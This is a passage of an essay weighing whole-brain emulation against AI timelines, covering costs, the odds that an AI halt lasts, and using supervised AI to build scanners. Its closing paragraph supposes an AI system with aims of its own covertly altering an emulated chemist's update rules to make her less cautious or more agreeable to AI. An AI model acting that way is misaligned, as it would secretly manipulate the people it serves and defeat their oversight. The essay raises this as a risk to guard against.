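So far, the spillover from neuroscience to AI has been too small to be a concern. The idea of a neural network came from biology, as did the layered networks that made computers good at recognising images. But backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owe little to neuroscience. Ideas have also moved from computer science to neuroscience. Computer scientists had a theory of learning from errors in predicted reward in 1988, and neuroscientists found in the 1990s that dopamine neurons behave much as it describes.

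If neuroscience now supplies 3 percent of AI progress, and $100 million pays for 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience, then spending that sum on emulation brings AI forward by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

Both inputs are guesses, but they would have to be far too low before the result became alarming.

This answer is good for the next $100 million of funding but poor for a project that is close to success. Neuroscience has given AI little partly because scientists still don't know how the brain learns. A laboratory that found out would know something no previous neuroscientist did, so we couldn't judge the value of its discovery from past averages. Some people would certainly try to use the discovery. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

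### How far apart they are in late 2026

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the 2090s.

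That forecast is for emulating a generic human. Schons treats copying an individual as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it. He took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but says he is now less sure, given how fast AI is advancing.

The 2023 talk behind *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* was more ambitious. In it, davidad said he had found a concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Researchers would label the proteins in a preserved brain's cell membranes and scan the brain by expansion microscopy, using a huge number of light microscopes. They would also record the activity of organoids (small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory), scan them, and train a model to predict the activity from the scans. They would then apply the model to the scan of the human brain.

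The plan concentrates on membranes because people can think and react in a fraction of a second. In that time, chemicals can't drift further than across a synapse, so any other signals involved must be electrical, and the brain's voltages lie across cell membranes. A scan of the membranes, the synapses and a few dozen important proteins might therefore be enough.

By the dialogue's estimate, imaging a human central nervous system in ten years would take $120 billion worth of microscopes. The tissue swells from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres, which would require some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. The faster microscopes described in the previous section would enormously reduce the number needed. If researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells, they could use X-rays instead, with 300 beamlines costing about $3 billion. One participant thought there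 was about a 70 percent chance that the proteins would be a serious obstacle.

Another participant worried more about the research process. When a simulation disagrees with the living tissue, the cause may be the software, the scan, the recording or an unknown mechanism. Scientists could spend years adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data. Organoids would help because researchers can test them quickly, but an organoid doesn't do anything that would show whether its emulation works. A commenter would rather finish emulating a worm first, pointing out that *C. elegans* stores some of what it learns in chemical changes inside its neurons, which a scan of membranes might miss.

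The most damaging objection is that the emulations may be unable to learn, which the engineers would need to do. The argument from reaction times doesn't address this. Commenters on the dialogue considered a student who is scanned just before the International Mathematical Olympiad and emulated without any ability to change her synapses. She might well pass the exam, since she did most of her learning beforehand, but she could not master a new field. A commenter, evidently davidad, agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to form memories. He added that he was not pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if the emulations could learn.

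AI already does some molecular engineering, such as designing proteins, and AI companies want it to do research more broadly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI research happens mostly on computers, where an experiment may take minutes. An AI system that is good at this research would still have to wait for a microscope to cool in the laboratory. But so would an emulated engineer, and the plan needs emulations only for the thinking.

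Forecasts for AI vary widely. In July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. An AI system could replace the laboratory's engineers long before it met that standard.

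Emulation could still come first if the slow forecasts for AI and the fast forecasts for emulation are both right, and if copying a particular person takes little longer than building a generic emulation. Each of these is possible, but it would be strange to plan on all three.

Even a successful campaign to slow AI down would probably not let emulations arrive first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The wait for emulations, until the late 2040s, is more than twenty years, so two more years would cover less than a tenth of it.

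### A long halt to AI development

A much longer halt could give emulation the time it needs. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Such a ban has no fixed end and could in principle last decades. More recent proposals are milder. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay that calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would reveal everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. They would still build towards superintelligence, but more slowly.

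A twenty-year halt would have to survive several changes of government in many countries. If it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting twenty years is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk must be no more than about 3.4 percent. If human emulation takes another fifty years, as Schons allows, the halt must last seventy years, and an even chance of that requires a yearly risk of no more than about 1 percent.

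The halt would also need unusual rules. It would have to cover brain-like AI, or emulation research would become the best legal route to a powerful AI system. It would have to let the laboratory run hundreds of thousands of AI processors for its twenty engineers, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that the processors were running emulations. It would have to permit the software that traces neurons, which relies on machine learning, and would then probably also permit specialised programs for designing proteins and molecular tools.

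More funding could bring emulations sooner. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and a government that had stopped AI development might move some of that field's money and talent to emulation. A bigger budget would greatly speed up scanning, because many microscopes can run at once. It would help less with experiments that depend on one another, or with neurons grown in a dish, which need months to mature.

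A long halt to AI makes emulation possible, but the laboratory's living engineers would keep working during it, which leaves less time for emulations to save. In the hypothetical project from the section on fast thinking, those engineers need 30 years to reach an assembler, 18 for thinking and 12 for waiting. Suppose emulations arrive after 20 years, when the thinking and waiting are each two thirds done. Six years of thinking and four of waiting remain. An emulated team with a speedup of 5 would finish them in 5.2 years instead of 10. After two decades of halted AI and tens of billions of dollars, emulation would therefore bring the assembler forward by less than five years.

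A halt would help emulation more if the living engineers got stuck, or if the halt were sure to end soon after the emulations arrived. Then a few years of fast, trusted work could matter a lot. Planning for this would require predicting, to within a few years, when an international agreement would end.

### Scanners built by AI

Another way to save the plan is to let AI arrive first and use it only for a limited job. An AI system of about human ability, under close supervision, would design the scanning equipment and work out the update rules, which might shorten twenty years of research to one or two. People would then scan the engineers' brains and give the emulations control of the assembler.

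AI would easily speed up some of the work, and the dialogue about davidad's plan ranks the steps by how soon it could help. Image processing comes first, since deep learning was already speeding it up in 2017. Next come modelling neural activity, finding cleverer ways to use microscopes, and designing the microscopes, in that order. Managing the factory that builds and repairs the microscopes comes last, and would take an AI system close to superintelligence. The participants thought that building things, running experiments and working out what was missing would limit how fast the work could go.

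Schons also doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of dependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry. Researchers need some results from slow-growing neurons in dishes before an emulated mouse is worth testing, and they need a convincing mouse emulation before they scan a person. Preparing the human brain takes several more weeks. With about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, the sequence might take six months after human-level AI arrives. A year or more is more likely, and tests on monkeys would add more time.

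Everyone would have to hold AI at that level in the meantime. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If a year-long project began with an AI system that could do a week's work, its competitors would have systems that could do two months' work by the end. The emulations would therefore need a halt in AI development here too, though a far shorter one than before.

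Using AI to develop brain emulation has some advantages over using it to design the assembler. A faulty replicator could endanger everyone, not just the volunteers whom a faulty scanner endangers. People can check a traced neuron against the original images and test an emulated mouse in a maze. Narrow programs that only trace cells or fit equations might do much of the work.

The update rules, which govern how the emulated chemist learns, are harder to hand over to AI safely. An AI system able to work them out would need to plan experiments, invent explanations and notice what everyone else had missed, which is most of what the laboratory wanted from its engineers. Such a system could probably develop molecular tools too, and its owner would be tempted to let it. If nobody trusts it with molecular tools because it might have aims of its own, nobody should trust it with the update rules either.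 It could make the emulated chemist a little less cautious each month, or a little more willing to agree with AI systems, and nobody could compare her with the original chemist, who would be dead.
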